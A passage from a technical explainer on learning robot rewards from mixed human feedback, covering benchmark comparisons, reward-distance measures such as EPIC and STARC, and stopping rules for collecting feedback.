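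More often, the new type takes the place of feedback that would have been more useful. In the main grid tests, MAVRL's combined estimate used 385 pieces of feedback, while the estimates from a single type used between 1 and 256. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with a fixed total of 64 pieces, or 256 in Lunar Lander, and searched for the best split between the types in each combination. In the grids, using only one informative type often beat dividing the total among several, and the best combinations were pairs. In the control tasks, combinations generally matched or beat the best single type, although none beat demonstrations alone in Lunar Lander. The researchers scored each split using the true reward, which a robot in use wouldn't know, so it couldn't have found these splits itself.

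Brown and colleagues also kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant when they compared mixtures. These are LEOPARD's average final scores, where higher is better:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
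| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Using all three types was never the best choice. The paper's text says it was best in Cliff Walking, but the table of final scores doesn't support this. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations gave the most consistent results, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. Bad demonstrations helped in Cliff Walking, where a fall is by far the worst outcome, but lowered the scores in Half Cheetah and Ant.

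Mehta and Losey found a clearer benefit from mixing feedback types. With six pieces of simulated feedback, their method had lower regret with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together than with any one or two of them. But corrections alone did better than an equal split of corrections and comparisons. Mehta and Losey attribute the strength of corrections to their timing, which lets the person respond to what the robot has learned so far.

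In the rug example, too, the content of the feedback matters more than the number of types. Replacing "A over B" with "A over C" would raise the probability of H1 from 0.56 to 0.66, even though the robot would still have one demonstration, one comparison and one stop.

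## Testing the learned reward and deciding when to stop collecting

The usual test of a learned reward is to hold back some of the person's answers and see how well the reward predicts them. This takes little effort and catches a model that has merely memorised its training data. But held-out answers of the same type can't distinguish between rewards that the training answers couldn't distinguish. Suppose the robot near the rug has seen only "A over B" answers, so it can't tell H1, the true reward, from H3, under which the goal is worth nothing. The table shows how H1 and H3 do on several tests at β = 1.

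| Test | H1 (true) | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a held-out "A over B" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a held-out demonstration of A | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Probability that the person lets route A finish | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour in the open room | Takes route A | Takes route A or stays put |
| Behaviour when the sofa blocks the way round | Stays put | Stays put |
| Behaviour when the sofa leaves a narrow gap | Goes through | Stays put |

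Predicting another type of feedback exposes the error here because demonstrations and uninterrupted runs depend on the goal's weight. A poor score doesn't identify the problem, because a bad β or choice set for the new type could also cause it. A good score doesn't prove that the reward is correct either, since a reward for stepping on the mat would pass every test of this kind in the house where the doormat lies in front of the goal.

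Held-out comparisons are more useful if they cover runs that differ in many ways. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for such a test, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The score runs from −1 to 1 and can be computed without knowing the true reward. On all six pairs of routes near the rug, H1 scores 1, H3 scores 0.82 and H2 scores 0.41. On "A over B" alone, H3 also scores 1.

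### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that accuracy on held-out comparisons can guarantee little. They trained rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
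|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's head. The held-out comparisons didn't reveal this because the test runs came from the same source as the training runs. Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably improve behaviour. With simulated labelling noise, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% trained on less data.

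Tien and colleagues also checked whether the problem lay in the reward or the policy training by scoring both policies with the learned reward. In all three tasks the bad policy scored higher, so the problem was the reward. If the good policy had scored higher, the problem would have been that training failed to find it. When the true reward isn't known, a good demonstration can take the place of the good policy.

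### Regret and human judgement

When researchers know the true reward, the most direct measure is the regret of a policy trained on the learned reward. This takes a full training run, and the result covers only the environment they used. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has swapped a person's second and third choices. It still goes to the first choice, so nobody notices the mistake until that choice is out of reach. A test should therefore include rooms where the robot's usual best option is missing or where it has to take a risk. The narrow gap does this for H1 and H3, but the blocked room doesn't.

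With real people, there is no true reward to check the learned one against, but people can judge the trained policy's behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes RoboArena, which collects double-blind human comparisons of fixed policies and uses them to rank the policies. Such comparisons catch faults that held-out comparisons of old runs miss, because people see what the trained policy does. They can't show what behaviour the same reward would lead to in another setting.

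### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, since doubling a reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these differences in two steps. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

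C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, b, u) − R(s, b, u) − γ · R(v, b, u)],

where E averages over random states u and v and a random action b. If shaping adds 4 to every step onto the rug, it also takes 4 off every step away from it (ignoring discounting). The standard form adds the average reward for leaving the new state, so the two changes cancel. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

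Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, even in an environment with different dynamics, if the coverage includes the steps that the best policies take. They also use a simpler measure for comparison, based on the correlation between the returns of whole runs, which shows why coverage matters. Over all four routes near the rug, the distance from H1 is 0.29 for H3 and 0.47 for H2, but over routes A and B alone, the distance between H1 and H3 is 0.

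They tested EPIC in a simulated maze, using random runs for coverage, and then moved the wall. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the original maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
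| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the distance measure fail. It matches the true reward except for a larger prize at a spot that random runs rarely reach. The distance rose to 0.40 when they measured it on a mix of random and expert runs. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary learned rewards. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels, but they were further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. The data used to measure the distance should therefore include runs of the trained policy.

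*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC because it gives no bound on regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. It defines a family of distances that bound this kind of regret from above and below. In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. However, STARC distances depend on how the environment works, so they have to be recalculated for each new room.

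All these distances compare the learned reward with a second one. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting those that agree. A reward learned from demonstrations could be checked this way against one learned from stops. However, agreement is weak evidence that the rewards are correct if the person held the same false belief throughout, such as that the robot's wheels were muddy.

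### Two criteria for enough feedback

In their workshop paper, Larian and colleagues compared two rules for deciding when a robot has had enough feedback. One looks at the remaining uncertainty about the reward. If H is the entropy of the posterior, the robot's confidence is

(H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min),

where H_max and H_min are the largest and smallest entropies seen in calibration runs. The robot stops asking when its confidence reaches a threshold τ.

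The other rule looks at normalised regret,

(V\* − V_robot) / (V\* − V_random),

where the three values are the expected returns of the best policy, the robot's policy and a random policy. As in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops when the posterior probability that its normalised regret is at most ε reaches α, for example 95%.

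*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) developed this rule for demonstrations. Since the robot doesn't know the true reward, it draws many candidates from the posterior, calculates its regret under each and sorts the results. Its bound is a value slightly above the sample's 95th percentile, in case the sampled regrets are too low by chance. At least 59 independent candidates are needed for 95% confidence in this bound, because with fewer there is more than a 5% chance that even the largest sampled regret is below the true 95th percentile.

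The rug example shows how the rules differ. After a demonstration of A, the answer "A over B" and a stop of B, the posteriors were 0.56, 0.03 and 0.41. The robot still has 1.13 of its original 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the entropy rule would normally ask for more. Under the regret rule, the answer depends on the room:

| Room | What the robot does | Probability that this is the best choice | Enough feedback at α = 95%? |
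|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Takes route A | 1.00 | Yes |
| Sofa blocks the way round | Stays put | 0.97 | Yes |
| Narrow gap | Stays put | 0.41 | No |

Larian and colleagues tested the rules in a five-by-five grid with simulated feedback, adding a third rule that stops collection when further feedback no longer changes the result. They ran 20 repetitions with up to 15 demonstrations, or up to 40 pieces of each other type of feedback. The regret bound fell almost to zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons, it fell and then levelled off above zero. It fell faster with corrections than with comparisons, and with emergency stops it fluctuated without settling.

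The next table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a rule's "enough" declarations were correct with how often it declared "enough" when there was enough. A perfect score is 1.

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No further change | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The regret rule did best except with emergency stops, where the third rule scored slightly higher. That score is not a reason to prefer the third rule, because emergency stops barely changed the posterior, and the rule wrongly counts this lack of change as success. Only the scores for demonstrations are good enough to rely on.

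The regret rule has an advantage because a robot can often act well without knowing the reward precisely. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that once a robot knows which of two actions is better, learning by how much may not change what it does, even if it is still uncertain about the reward. They therefore choose demonstrations by how much they expect each one to reveal about the robot's regret.

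The size of the advantage in Larian and colleagues' table is less certain. They averaged each score over a range of thresholds. The entropy rule's thresholds went up to 0.6, but confidence in their plot reaches only 0.25 over 28 pieces of feedback, so at many settings the rule may never have stopped collection. Some of the regret thresholds were also lenient enough to accept policies worse than random.

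A study by Trinh and colleagues with 11 people offers some support for the regret rule. With that rule, people had to demonstrate an action in 22% of the states in a grid and 25% in a driving task, compared with 64% and 60% with a rule that tested the policy on held-out demonstrations. People's ratings of the resulting policies didn't differ significantly.

### When the bound is confidently wrong

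A regret bound is computed from the posterior, so its accuracy depends on the observation model. Suppose the person with the coarse joystick demonstrates B twice, and the robot again assumes that all four routes were available. It now gives H2 a probability of 99%, and more demonstrations would only raise that probability. In the blocked room it would cross, and its 95% bound on regret is zero. Its true normalised regret is 0.75, if a random policy picks evenly among the three remaining routes.

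Occasional poor demonstrations do less harm. In a small simulation by Trinh and colleagues, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time until about 20% of them were suboptimal. The simulation varied the number of poor demonstrations but didn't test a robot that misunderstood why the person gave them.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which audits the rewards of language models, adds data in rounds and measures the spread of the posterior after each one. A shrinking spread means the data are resolving the ambiguity. If it grows, the data may conflict or the reward model may be misspecified. In the joystick example, uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 0.68 and then to 0.10. If the person then stops the robot on route B, uncertainty rises to 0.44 bits. A second type of feedback can therefore reveal a mistake that more demonstrations would have hidden,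 so it is worth collecting some even after the bound looks satisfactory.

### Typical faults and how to find them

Rewards learned from demonstrations are often flat, or nearly arbitrary, away from the demonstrated paths. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the two demonstration-based rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Policies trained from scratch on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, because they entered areas where the reward was wrong. Good checks therefore include training a new policy on the learned reward and starting the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went.

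A reward learned from comparisons can be high in states that good runs merely pass through, as Baur and colleagues saw in their grids. This is harmless if the extra reward is only potential shaping, which cancels over a loop. Scoring a run that repeatedly leaves the state and returns shows whether it cancels. If circling scores higher than finishing the task, maximizing the learned reward favors never finishing.

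Emergency stops can teach a robot to do nothing, like the lander that stayed in the air. A tester can check for this by comparing the learned reward for an idle run with that for a successful one. Muslimani and colleagues use the example of a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A reward that only penalises crashes would tie the first two outcomes but still score 0.82 on their coefficient. The coefficient averages over all pairs, so the tester should check that pair separately. The example also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash. Its average return is 4, so it should rank above staying parked. A reward that ranks it lower makes the car too cautious, even if it orders the three certain outcomes correctly.

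| Feedback | Typical fault | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Flat or arbitrary reward away from the demonstrated paths | A newly trained policy does much worse than one that learned alongside the reward | Start the robot in places the person never visited |
| Comparisons | High reward on states that are merely often visited | The robot lingers or circles instead of finishing | Score a loop through the state against a finished run |
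| Stops | No reward for doing the task | Few stops and little progress | Score an idle run against a successful one, and against a small risk of failure |
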